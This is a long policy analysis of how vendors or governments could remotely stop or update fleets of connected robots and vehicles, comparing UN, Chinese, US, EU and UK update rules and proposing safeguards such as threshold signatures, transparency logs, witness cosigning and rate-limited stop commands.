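The case closest to recorded misuse involves power inverters, which the FCC listed on the same day. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, and linked the incident to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. If the report is right, a vendor in China has already switched off customers' equipment abroad. But the reported motive was commercial, and an American or European vendor could do the same.

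Dependence on Chinese supply is better documented than hostile intent. Chinese vendors dominate the market for robot vacuums. The Commerce Department has been separately investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, submitted comments to that investigation. China's later controls on robot joints gave a concrete example to support the American argument that this dependence is a risk. From 29 December, an American company that builds heavy four-legged robots with Chinese joints may have to wait for a licence from Beijing.

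Supply dependence and remote control are different problems, though. If China stopped exporting joints, American factories would have trouble building new robots, but the robots already in use would keep working. A stop command from a vendor would disable those existing robots even if American factories had plenty of parts. A ban on new foreign models may eventually reduce supply dependence, but it does little about remote control until the older robots wear out, and then only if the vendors of their replacements are harder to coerce.

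### Rules by country and rules by design

The best argument for considering a vendor's country is that one government could act on many vendors at once. Take five vendors, and suppose that each has a 2% chance in a given year that an intruder stops its whole fleet. If these events are independent, the chance that all five fleets stop in the same year is

0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion.

Now suppose all five vendors are subject to the same government, and the yearly chance of it ordering them all to stop their fleets is one in a thousand. That is a twentieth of the yearly risk each vendor faces from intruders, but it makes a simultaneous stop about 300,000 times more likely. These figures are invented, and vendors in different countries may still share a cloud provider or a communications module, which would also make a simultaneous stop more likely. Still, a city can reasonably avoid buying all its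 buses from companies subject to one foreign government, even if each bus passes every security test.

This argument supports limiting reliance on any one source more than banning everything foreign. A mixed fleet of buses from Germany, South Korea and the United States would be less likely to fail all at once than a fleet from any one of those countries. The FCC's listing treats robots from allied countries like Chinese ones, which makes it harder for American buyers to spread their risk.

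Rules on product design apply to every vendor. A regulator could require a robot to keep its basic functions when offline, ask its owner before installing an update, or ignore any command not on a published list. A laboratory can test these features on a robot from any country. Unlike a ban on foreign products, these features also protect owners against intruders, careless employees and their own government.

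A laboratory tests only the software installed on the robot at the time. A vendor that holds the signing key can replace that software the next day, and the new version may no longer ask the owner for permission. Design rules are therefore most reliable for features that an update can't change, such as a physical switch that disconnects the radio or a speed limit built into the motor circuit. For all other features, someone also has to check the updates.

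For a household vacuum, a switch to disconnect it and a working offline mode would probably protect the owner better than a label showing where the parts came from. These measures are less suitable for a bus fleet, because its operator may need the connection every day. Few operators can inspect a vendor's code, and stopping all the buses at once could leave a city without transport. Until operators can check or refuse what a vendor sends, it makes sense for them to consider which government could pressure the vendor.

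## Rules that already require approval or notice of software updates

Few officials see a software update before the vendor sends it. Vehicle rules come closest to requiring such a review, because in most countries a regulator must certify a vehicle's design before anyone may sell it, a step known as *type approval*. An over-the-air update can change the design after approval, so regulators have had to decide how far the original approval should still apply.

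### UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates. Both have been in force since January 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists 61 parties to Regulation 156. The United States and China are not among them, although China has written similar rules.

According to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the European Union has applied the update rule to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 the rule has also applied to new vehicles of older types if their maker sends updates that affect approved features. Both regulations cover cars, buses and lorries, but not household robots.

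A maker needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, the set of procedures it follows for every update. Take a maker that wants to change the battery software on its buses. Under the text of Regulation 156 published by the UN (2021), its procedures must include these steps:

1. Identify which buses will get the update, and check that it suits the hardware and software they were last known to have.
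2. Find out which other systems depend on the one that will change.
3. Assess whether the update affects any system that a regulator has approved, such as the brakes, or turns on a function that the bus didn't have at approval.
4. Test the update and protect the file against tampering.
5. Record the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, the buses it is meant for, and whether the maker asked a regulator to approve it.

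The bus must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the bus must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not require a staged rollout, so a maker can comply and still update all its buses in the same hour.

The maker needs a regulator's agreement only if the update changes something that the regulator approved. It must then report the change, and the regulator can accept it under the existing approval or ask for new tests. The outcome may be an extended approval or a new one. But the maker decides in step 3 whether the update changes anything approved. If it concludes that the update doesn't, it records its reasoning and can send the update without outside review.

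That judgement can be wrong. The Jeep update of October 2025 was meant for the system behind the central screen, yet it cut drive power in some cars. Step 2 is there to catch hidden connections like this one, but it works only if the engineers know about them or find them in testing.

### What the user learns

Before an update, the vehicle's user must be able to find out what the update is for, any changes it makes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. The regulation does not require the user to agree to the update.

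It also defines "vehicle user" broadly enough to include the manufacturer's employees, along with drivers, owners and a fleet manager's staff. Under a literal reading, a maker could meet the duty by informing one of its own staff. A regulator would probably not accept that for a private car, but for a bus fleet under a maintenance contract, the wording leaves some doubt about whether the bus company must be told about an update at all. An operator like Ruter would do better to require advance notice in its contract.

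### Why regulators audit the process

The Dutch approval authority audits a maker's update system and issues a certificate for up to three years, according to RDW's *Software updates*. Its British counterpart, the VCA, reviews a maker's documents and interviews the people involved. Both regulations also require the authority to test a sample vehicle to see whether the maker has built in the measures it described. The VCA's favourable finding on Yutong's buses was also about update procedures.

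The volume of updates makes it hard to do more. Suppose an authority is responsible for 50 makers with ten models each, and every model gets one update a month. The authority would receive

50 × 10 × 12 = 6,000 updates a year,

or about 24 every working day. These numbers are invented, but real updates can contain millions of lines of code, and a security patch can't wait in a queue for weeks. An authority that approved each file would also take on some of the blame if one went wrong. Under the present system, as RDW stresses, the maker remains responsible for the vehicle throughout its life. Singapore's transport authority does approve each update to its electric buses, but it deals with only one city's public fleet.

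An audit is good at finding careless makers, such as one that doesn't know which software its vehicles run. It offers little protection against a maker that usually follows its procedures but ignores them for one update, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

The records could help investigators afterwards. For approved systems with a software identification number, the maker must keep a register of every software version, with integrity data such as a hash. An inspector could compute the hash of the software on a suspicious bus and compare it with the register. A mismatch would reveal a file that an intruder had installed, or one that the maker had sent to a single bus without recording it. Inspectors would have to read the software itself, because a tampered file can report a false version number. The check also relies on the maker to keep the register accurate.

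Responsibility can also be split between two authorities. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for makers that work with several authorities. By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal. The UN forum had already adopted a revision of Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, but it mainly concerned software identification numbers.

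### How the UN rules treat a stop command

Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". A message that lowers a bus's charging limit might count as an update if the maker sends it as part of such a package. A plain instruction to stop does not count because it leaves the software unchanged, so the regulation doesn't require the maker to assess the command, record it or tell the user about it.

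UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires makers to assess the risk of attacks through the servers that communicate with their vehicles. The first threat it lists is staff abusing their privileges, and it lists vehicle functions that stop working as a possible result. Makers must take proportionate measures against these risks and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work.

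The maker must therefore guard against an engineer who stops a hundred buses out of spite. The regulation offers less protection if the chief executive orders the buses stopped, because it relies on the maker to protect the vehicle. It does not require the maker to get approval for a command from anyone outside the company, or to tell them about it.

If a maker loses its cybersecurity certificate, the authority must reconsider the approval of its vehicle types and may withdraw it. When the update certificate expires, however, existing approvals remain valid under the original text of Regulation 156.

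### Filing before release in China

China requires makers to tell the government about an update before they send it. On 25 February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator, SAMR, issued a joint notice on connected cars. The law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* explains how it sorts updates by their effect:

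| Effect of the update | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File details with the authorities |
| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the changed product, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving | Get a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Repairs a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

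A maker may release the most routine updates once it has filed. Filing only notifies officials, who don't have to test the software or agree to it. But it gives them a list of updates they can inspect, which no authority has under the UN rules.

The duty to stop production when an update repairs a defect is meant to keep makers from hiding faults. If a battery tends to overheat, for example, the maker could send an update that lowers the maximum charge and describe it as an optimisation. The cars would be safer, but owners would lose some range without learning why, and no recall would appear in any public record. SAMR reviews the filings and inspects makers' methods partly to catch such cases. To catch this one, officials would have to notice that a small change in charging was a repair, so detection depends heavily on how honestly the maker describes the update.

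The notice sets no penalties of its own, so older laws apply, and their fines are modest. A maker that fails to file required information or a recall plan, and ignores an order to correct this, faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $28,000). A recall of a popular model would cost far more. In serious cases, a maker that refuses to cooperate with a defect investigation can lose its licence.

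China's national standard, SAMR and SAC's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024), has applied to newly submitted vehicle types since 1 January 2026. It resembles UN Regulation 156, which influenced it according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*. But the Chinese standard requires the user to confirm each over-the-air update before it starts. Testers check this by recording the options offered and the result of choosing each one. They also make an update fail on purpose to see whether the car recovers. People inside the car must be able to unlock the doors during an update.

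Confirmation lets owners refuse an update, though few will be able to judge what they are accepting. It is more useful to a bus company, which could try the update on one bus first.

SAMR has been planning tighter rules. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reported that an August 2025 draft would ban makers from releasing updates without filing them first. That October, an official announced plans for a reporting system for remote upgrades, according to *China plans corporate reporting system to bolster EV safety* (Cheng, 2025).

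These rules do little to protect a foreign bus operator that fears an order from Beijing. The notice covers vehicles approved for the Chinese market, and makers file their updates with the Chinese government. The filing system would not stop a harmful update that the government itself wanted. The rules on updates also don't require makers to file remote commands.

### American recalls and Tesla's update of December 2023

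The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and may then sell and update them without asking the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. They may not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires. If a maker concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report this to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. The repair can be an over-the-air update, but it still counts as a recall.

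US regulators, like China's, worry that makers will repair defects quietly. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In October the agency wrote to Tesla to ask why it had not filed a recall, and pointed out that makers must file one when they use an update to reduce the risk from a safety defect.

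The investigation led to a much larger recall in December 2023, covering just over two million cars, nearly all those Tesla had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars anyway. Its update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla began sending the update within days, and it could reach the cars faster than workshop repairs could have.

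In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash and its own early tests of them had raised concerns. The agency soon counted 20 crashes of updated cars.

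NHTSA questioned a part of the recall update that took effect only if the owner opted in and that a driver could easily reverse. It also asked why later Tesla updates that seemed to deal with the same problems were not part of the recall.

Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because a system on two million cars will be involved in some crashes however well it works. To judge the effect, the agency would need to compare crash rates for similar driving before and after the update. But the case does show that under American law, the maker designs the remedy and sends it to the fleet before the regulator looks for evidence that it was good enough. Owners' consent can even reduce safety here, since drivers who dislike the warnings are the most likely to switch them off.

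One clear advantage of this approach is that recalls are public, so anyone can read Jeep's account of its faulty update. Under the UN rules, a maker gives its update records to the authorities on request, and outsiders rarely see them. For a deliberate shutdown, though, a report five working days later would mainly help investigators. American recall law has no separate rule for remote commands.

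### European rules for household robots

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will set security rules from December 2027 for almost every product with a network connection, including robot vacuums. It exempts vehicles that already fall under type approval. The Act treats a maker's servers as part of the product if the product needs them for one of its functions, so a vacuum maker will have to secure its message broker as well as the vacuum.

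The maker must provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time, and must tell buyers the month and year support ends. The maker must also send security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. An owner could then accept a patch without accepting a redesigned app or a new way of collecting floor plans. Security updates may install automatically by default, but the owner must be able to postpone them or opt out.

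No official has to see these updates in advance. The makers of most household robots will assess their own products. Stricter rules apply to some categories, such as internet-connected toys that interact socially with children, which might include a robot like Moxie. The maker can still assess such a product itself if it fully follows recognised EU standards or has a suitable certificate. Otherwise an outside body must be involved before the product is sold, but it would not examine every later update.

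The Act does require makers to tell authorities about attacks, under a duty set to begin on 11 September 2026. A maker that discovers someone exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. This duty also covers products sold before the Act applies in full. It might not have covered the DJI case even if it had been in force then, because the man who gained access to thousands of vacuums reported the flaw and was not attacking anyone.

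The Act requires makers to prevent unauthorised access and to protect a product's basic functions against attacks. A command from the maker's own console is authorised, so these provisions don't restrict it. The Act also requires a maker to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it stops operating. Moxie's owners got such a warning, but the Act would not have kept the servers running.

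The EU's Machinery Regulation covers physical safety. The version adopted in 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes most household appliances with a radio connection, so it probably doesn't cover robot vacuums. Robot lawn mowers have traditionally counted as machinery. A home humanoid is harder to classify because it is sold for housework but can injure someone by falling on them.

Robots that the regulation covers must record changes to their safety software and keep a log of the versions for five years after each upload. National authorities can request this log. If a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an outside body must examine the design, and the maker must tell that body about later design changes that could affect safety. Makers could therefore have to involve that body before some updates to a robot's neural network, if the network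 performs a safety function and counts as "self-evolving". A network whose weights change only when the maker replaces them may not count.

This regulation also requires, rather than limits, the ability to stop some machines remotely. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The drafters were thinking of a machine about to hurt someone. Requiring a second person's approval would be foolish for a single dangerous mower, but the regulation doesn't require it even when a supervisor stops a thousand machines.

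### British law, American labels and undisclosed support periods

Since 29 April 2024, British product-security law has required makers of connected consumer products to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for people who find security flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law does not set a minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by promising to support a robot for one year. Buyers can compare the periods that different makers promise.

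The password rule would prohibit some of the worst flaws researchers found, such as a login that works on every robot of a model. But the law does not require makers to notify an authority of an update, ask for the owner's consent or justify a stop command.

The American equivalent is voluntary. In March 2024 the FCC created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a label for connected consumer products that pass a security test. A code on the label is meant to link to a page showing when support ends and whether updates install automatically. The programme has had trouble getting started, and UL Solutions, the testing company the FCC had picked to lead it, withdrew in December 2025. Equipment on the Covered List can't get the label, so new foreign-made robots are ineligible however secure they are.

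Without such a label, American buyers often can't find out how long a product will get updates. In November 2024 staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, published a survey of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. They looked at each product's web page for a statement of how long the maker would provide software updates. They found none for 163 products, or

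163 ÷ 184 ≈ 89%.

Makers disclosed an update period for only 21 of the products surveyed. Some of the other 163 may still have received updates for many years, because the survey measured disclosure and not the updates makers provided. It also covered a range of connected devices, and its results can't be used to calculate a separate rate for household robots.

The staff warned that failing to disclose how long a product's software will be supported could break existing law. For products that cost more than $15 and come with a written warranty, sellers must let shoppers see the warranty terms before they buy. A maker that suggests a product will last, and then withdraws the software the product needs, may also be deceiving its customers. The commission could make these arguments in a lawsuit against a particular company, but the survey did not create a duty to disclose a support period.

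### How the rules compare

The table sets out what each regime requires for an ordinary update and for a stop command. "Notice" means notice to a public authority.

| Regime | Approval or notice before an update | Notice afterwards | Owner's consent | Stop commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 (vehicles) | Approval only if the update affects approved features | Update records on request; yearly security report | Not required, but the user must be able to learn of the update | Covered as a security risk; no approval or notice of each command |
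| China's 2025 notice and national standard (vehicles) | Notice of every update; permit for some | Authorities can inspect | Required | Not covered by the update rules |
| US vehicle-safety law | None | Recall report if there is a safety defect | Not required | No separate rule |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (most connected products) | None for ordinary updates | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Owner can opt out of automatic security updates | Protection against unauthorised access only |
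| EU Machinery Regulation (robot mowers and some other robots) | Outside examination for some machine-learning safety functions | Log of safety software on request | Not required | Remote stop required for some autonomous machines |
| British product-security law (connected consumer products) | None | None | Not required | Not covered |
| US Cyber Trust Mark (voluntary label) | None for each update | None for each update | Not required | Not covered |

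## Whether fleet-wide commands need an independent check, and how one could work

None of the main rules on updates in Europe, China or the United States requires a vendor to get outside approval before it stops its machines. Engineers know how to build such a check. A well-designed robot already rejects software that lacks the vendor's signature, and the vendor could program it to reject certain commands unless someone outside the company has signed them too. It is harder to decide who that outside signer should be, which commands should need the extra signature, and whether the delay would do more harm than the misuse it prevents.

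### The case for a check

The simplest argument for an independent check is that one person at a vendor's console may be able to stop a whole fleet of buses within hours, while a saboteur working by hand would have to visit each bus. Gabriel Lim adds in *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, that a hostile state might not have to stop anything, because the threat alone could make a country give in. If so, a check would be useful even if nobody ever sent the command, because the threat is less believable when the vendor can't act alone.

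An independent check would also help guard against secret government orders, because at least one more organisation would have to learn of them. During Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016, the computer scientist Bryan Ford warned in Freedom to Tinker's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* that even if Apple won publicly, a government could still force it, or any other software maker, to sign altered software in secret. Publishing the source code does not remove this risk, because very few users build the software themselves to see whether it matches the version they received.

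A third argument concerns physical power. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, urged investors to approve a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion. According to The Autopian, one of its targets was delivering a million Optimus humanoid robots. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk said he wanted a strong influence over this "robot army", but not control of it. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes to have a say, but few enough that shareholders could still dismiss him if he went "insane".

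Musk was talking about shareholders' votes and did not mention signing keys. But the power to fire a chief executive is a slow safeguard, because shareholders may need weeks to use it and a command can reach a fleet in seconds. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order they think is wrong, whereas a robot checks only whether the order has a valid signature. So someone commanding a million capable robots would need far fewer willing helpers than someone commanding a million people. This is an inference about fleets that don't exist yet, and today's home humanoids are too few and too clumsy to give anyone that kind of power.

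### How Uptane divides the keys

Uptane is an open design for protecting software updates in vehicles. American researchers developed it with the US car industry, partly with money from the Department of Homeland Security. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues tested its security properties with formal mathematical methods, and they say it is widely expected to become the next standard for updating cars.

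*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) assumes that attackers will sometimes steal a key or break into a server, and tries to limit what they can then do. It divides the approval of an update between two services. The *image repository* lists every software file the maker has approved, with a hash of each. Staff sign this list, perhaps only once or twice a month, with keys kept offline. The *director* is an automated server that chooses which of these files each vehicle should install. It has to answer vehicles at any hour, so its keys stay online, where intruders can reach them more easily.

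An update to a bus would work like this:

1. The bus's main computer sends the director a list of the software that each of its controllers is running. Each controller signs its own entry.
2. The director looks up the bus and decides what it needs. It signs a fresh instruction that gives the serial number of each controller and the name and hash of the file it should install.
3. The main computer downloads this instruction and the catalogue, and checks that both give the same hash for each file.
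4. It downloads the files, checks them against that hash and passes them to the controllers. The more powerful controllers repeat the whole check, while weaker ones check only the director's instruction.
5. The controllers install the files, typically at the next restart, and report what they are now running.

Each service also divides its signing among four roles. *Root* lists the keys that the other roles may use and replaces them after a theft. *Targets* authenticates individual files, and *snapshot* shows which lists belong together. *Timestamp* shows whether those lists are current, so an attacker can't keep offering a bus outdated software.

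The most sensitive roles can use a *threshold signature*, a rule that a message is valid only if a set number of keyholders approve it. Uptane's deployment guide gives an example in which any five of eight administrators must sign a change to the root list. It suggests three out of four for the catalogue of files. Extra keys for the director's automated roles would not add protection, because an intruder who takes over the server can use every key on it.

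A thief with only the director's keys can't install new software on a controller that does the full check, but can still tell a bus to install genuine files that don't work together. That may be enough for someone who only wants to stop buses. An attacker who has the director's keys and has also taken over a bus's main computer can install anything on the weaker controllers. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend the full check for all safety-critical controllers. They advise makers never to remotely update a controller that can't do either check.

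Uptane protects a maker from intruders much better than it protects customers from the maker. Suppliers may sign their own files, but the maker decides which suppliers' keys are valid and can replace them. A chief executive who commands all the keyholders can get every signature the bus requires, and so can a government that commands the chief executive.

A bus operator could turn the same structure into a real veto, although Kuppusamy and colleagues do not suggest this. If Ruter ran the director and Yutong ran the image repository, a controller that did the full check would install only files that both had approved. Ruter already delays and inspects updates on their way to its buses, and this arrangement would make the bus itself enforce Ruter's decision. Ruter would have to run a secure server around the clock, and that server would be the only safeguard for the weaker controllers, which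 rely on the director alone.

### The arithmetic of three keyholders

Suppose three organisations each hold a key, and a fleet obeys a command only if two of them sign it. Let p be the chance that thieves steal any one key within a year. They need at least two keys, so the yearly chance that they can command the fleet is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 2%, the result is about 0.12%, a seventeenth of the risk with a single key.

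The same formula gives the chance that a legitimate command fails because too few keyholders answer. If each is unreachable 5% of the time, at least two will be unreachable about 0.7% of the time. Requiring all three signatures would make theft extremely unlikely, but then one absent keyholder is enough to block a command:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

| Rule | Thieves can command the fleet (per year) | A legitimate command fails |
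|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys is better than relying on a single key in both respects. But these figures are illustrative, and they depend on the keyholders failing independently. If all three store their keys in the same model of device, one flaw could expose every key.

The protection collapses if one government can compel all three. Suppose they are in the same country, and there is a 1% chance in a given year that its government orders them to sign. One order produces all the signatures, so the yearly risk becomes

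0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%.

Almost all of that risk comes from the government. Requiring all three signatures would reduce it only to 1.0%, and adding ten more keyholders in the same country would help just as little.

If the keyholders are in three countries whose governments each have an independent 1% chance of giving such an order, each key has about a 3% chance of being compromised. With two of three signatures required, the risk to the fleet is then about 0.26%, a quarter of what it was. Allied governments that coordinate their orders should count as one government.

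### Public logs and outside witnesses

Keyholders can refuse a file. A *transparency log* only makes the file's existence public. It is a record that its keeper can add to but can't alter without being found out, because each entry is tied to the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Here eₙ is the new entry, such as the hash and version number of an update, and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who has kept a recent one will notice.

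A robot can refuse any update without proof that it is in the log. A vendor that built a special version for one house would then have to list it publicly, where a researcher might notice two different hashes for the same version number. Web browsers use similar logs to expose forged website certificates.

The log's keeper could cheat by showing the robot one history and the public another. To discover this, the robot would have to compare notes with someone else, and an attacker who controls its internet connection can prevent that. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose a way to deliver the proof together with the file:

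1. The vendor recruits independent witnesses and stores their public keys in every device, next to its own.
2. Before it releases an update, it sends the witnesses the file or its hash.
3. Each witness makes whatever quick checks it can, for example that the vendor has not already released a different file under the same version number. Ideally, it also publishes a log of everything it signs.
4. The witnesses sign, and the vendor attaches their combined signature to the update.
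5. The device checks that enough witnesses have signed. It doesn't have to contact anyone to do so.

Ordinary signatures would take up more space with every witness, so the design adds them together. Each witness has a secret number x and publishes X = Gˣ, where G is a public value chosen so that nobody knows a practical way to work back from X to x. To sign a file f, the witness picks a fresh secret v and sends V = Gᵛ to the vendor. The vendor multiplies everyone's V together and computes c = H(V, f) from the result. Each witness answers with r = v − cx, and the vendor adds up the answers. The device then multiplies the witnesses' public keys together and tests whether

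Gʳ · Xᶜ = V.

This works because the cx in the exponent cancels, leaving Gᵛ. This happens with three witnesses or thousands, so the signature stays below 100 bytes when nearly all of them take part. In tests with simulated internet delays, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists which ones are missing, and the device checks whether enough others signed.

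Witnesses can also stop a vendor or log keeper from maintaining two histories. For example, a device might require signatures from seven of ten witnesses, at most three of whom are dishonest. Two conflicting histories would need 14 signatures in total, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those four would be honest and would refuse to sign both.

Ford suggested civil-liberties groups, software companies, corporate customers and other governments as witnesses, according to SC Magazine. In a passage quoted in the Cryptography mailing list's *Decentralized cosigning*, he described them as scattered around the world in different jurisdictions, as the arithmetic above requires. But the vendor has to choose the witnesses, because if anyone could join, an attacker would enrol thousands of fake ones.

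A witness's signature may confirm only that the witness has seen a file. Syta and colleagues suggest a separate signature for files that the witness has also validated. Validation could mean rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the result with the file, which can take hours but could expose malware inserted during the build. In the SolarWinds hack, which Uptane's first white paper cites as a warning, attackers used a tampered update to get into American government departments. Witnesses can make this comparison only if the vendor gives them the source code.

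Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) reports that Ford acknowledged co-signing can't detect a subtle flaw planted by an undercover employee, and can't prevent a government from forcing Apple to put a back door in every iPhone. The second limit is serious for fleets. Witnesses who only confirm that a file is public protect well against a secret update to one person's robot. But if a vendor sends the same harmful update to everyone, they will truthfully confirm that everyone got the same file. A check on fleet-wide commands therefore needs witnesses who are willing and allowed to refuse to sign.

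### Live commands and neural networks

A log of software does not record live commands, such as an instruction to stop. A vendor could log its commands too, but Syta and colleagues warn that co-signing by a large group is poorly suited to messages that a vendor must send individually, quickly and in large numbers.

A robot receives only the messages addressed to it, so it can't detect whether a million others have received the same one. If commands to individual robots need no outside signature, a vendor can get around a rule on fleet-wide commands by sending the same command to each robot separately.

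One possible solution, which is an inference from these designs and not something the papers propose, is an outside server that counts. Every remote stop would need that server's signature. The server would sign automatically up to a limit, say 100 stops an hour for a fleet of one million robots, and beyond that a person would have to approve. At 100 an hour, stopping the whole fleet would take

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 hours,

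or almost 14 months. A city with 100 buses would need a much lower limit, perhaps two an hour. The server would not have to see camera images or floor plans, but if it failed, nobody could remotely stop a dangerous robot, so there would have to be at least two of them.

Counting commands would not help the owner of a robot that depends on the vendor's cloud, as Moxie did.

Neural networks cause a different problem. A witness can confirm that every robot received the same file of weights, but not how the robots will behave. Rebuilding the file for comparison would mean repeating the training, which is expensive and may not give an identical result. That leaves testing. If a laboratory runs n trials and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in conditions like those of the test is below roughly

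3 ÷ n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the estimated upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a million robots that each do 100 tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The estimate also doesn't cover deliberately hidden behaviour, such as an action triggered by a spoken phrase that testers have no reason to try. For a strong robot, a force limit in the motor circuit protects better than a reviewer's signature on the model weights.

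### Delay, new targets, capture and cost

The most common worry about requiring an extra approval is that it slows down security patches. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018), in *Uptane*, write that attacks on vehicle software can endanger lives and that makers want to fix bugs as fast as they can. Examining a file is slow, but collecting signatures takes seconds if the witnesses only confirm that they have seen it.

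Syta and colleagues would let witnesses sign at once, keep checking, and raise an alarm if they later find a problem. By then some robots will have installed the file. If a vendor stages its rollout, the witnesses could review the file during the pause after the first stage, adding little or no delay for the rest of the fleet. During an attack, the vendor and its witnesses would have to choose between installing a patch nobody has examined and leaving the fleet unpatched. Installing the patch will usually be less risky.

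An independent check might even speed up patching, because owners may be less inclined to put off an update if they know outsiders have seen it. Schneier on Security's *Lots More Writing about the FBI vs. Apple* warned that people might stop installing security updates because they no longer trusted them, and called this one of the worst possible outcomes of the case. Nobody seems to have measured whether a check would speed up patching for robots.

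Outside keyholders also give intruders new targets. Stealing one outsider's key isn't enough to command the fleet, but a witness that receives a patch early could leak the flaw it fixes, and a group of witnesses could withhold their signatures to blackmail the vendor. Sending witnesses only a hash of the patch prevents leaks but also keeps them from examining the software. Against blackmail, Syta and colleagues suggest that a device should require many signatures for an automatic update and few or none if its owner starts the installation by hand. The vendor could then always ask owners to install an update manually, but an attacker who had stolen the vendor's signing key could use a convincing email to trick them into installing malicious software the same way.

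What if the outside body is itself captured? A regulator with the only second key could withhold patches to punish a company, or approve whatever its own government wanted. Under a plain two-of-three rule, two captured outsiders could even command the fleet without the vendor. It is safer to make the vendor's signature compulsory and require one of two outside signatures as well. The outsiders can then block a command but never send one. With the same 2% risk of theft for each key, the yearly chance that thieves can command the fleet is

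0.02 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.08%,

and a command from the vendor fails only when both outsiders are unreachable, 0.25% of the time. Syta and colleagues also describe dividing witnesses by region, so that no single region can approve a file by itself.

Governments may not allow this. China could forbid its vendors from giving foreigners a veto, and the United States could do the same. China's new export controls on software for legged robots might also require a vendor to get a licence before sending source code to a witness abroad, although the announcement does not address that case.

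According to its deployment guide, Uptane should add little expense if a maker includes it from the start, but adding it to an existing system can be costly. Recovery is also expensive if thieves take the maker's own keys to the image repository, since the guide advises updating every vehicle by hand, for example at a dealership.

Outside keyholders would need staff on call day and night. If that cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a vendor with five million robots would pay 40 cents per robot, while a start-up with 2,000 robots would pay $1,000 per robot, more than many robot vacuums cost. Small vendors would have to share a service, or a law could exempt fleets below a certain size. An exemption is easier to defend for vacuums than for humanoids, since even a few hundred strong robots could hurt people.

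### Owner consent, offline operation and stop switches

Some milder remedies need no new institution. For example, a robot can ask its owner before it installs an update. This lets owners refuse unwanted features, but it is a weak defence against an attack on the whole fleet. In a fleet of a million robots, if 80% of owners tap "accept" within a day, a harmful update still reaches 800,000 of them.

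Devices kept offline miss security patches unless someone installs them by hand, as staff do on Singapore's buses. The country has only 20 Yutong buses, according to RSIS, so this is manageable there, but no vendor could send a technician to millions of vacuums. Lim suggests a law that requires carmakers to disclose how their update systems work and restricts those systems where necessary, along with tests like Ruter's on several makes. He does not propose that Singapore ban connected vehicles, and thinks a ban would hurt its trade.

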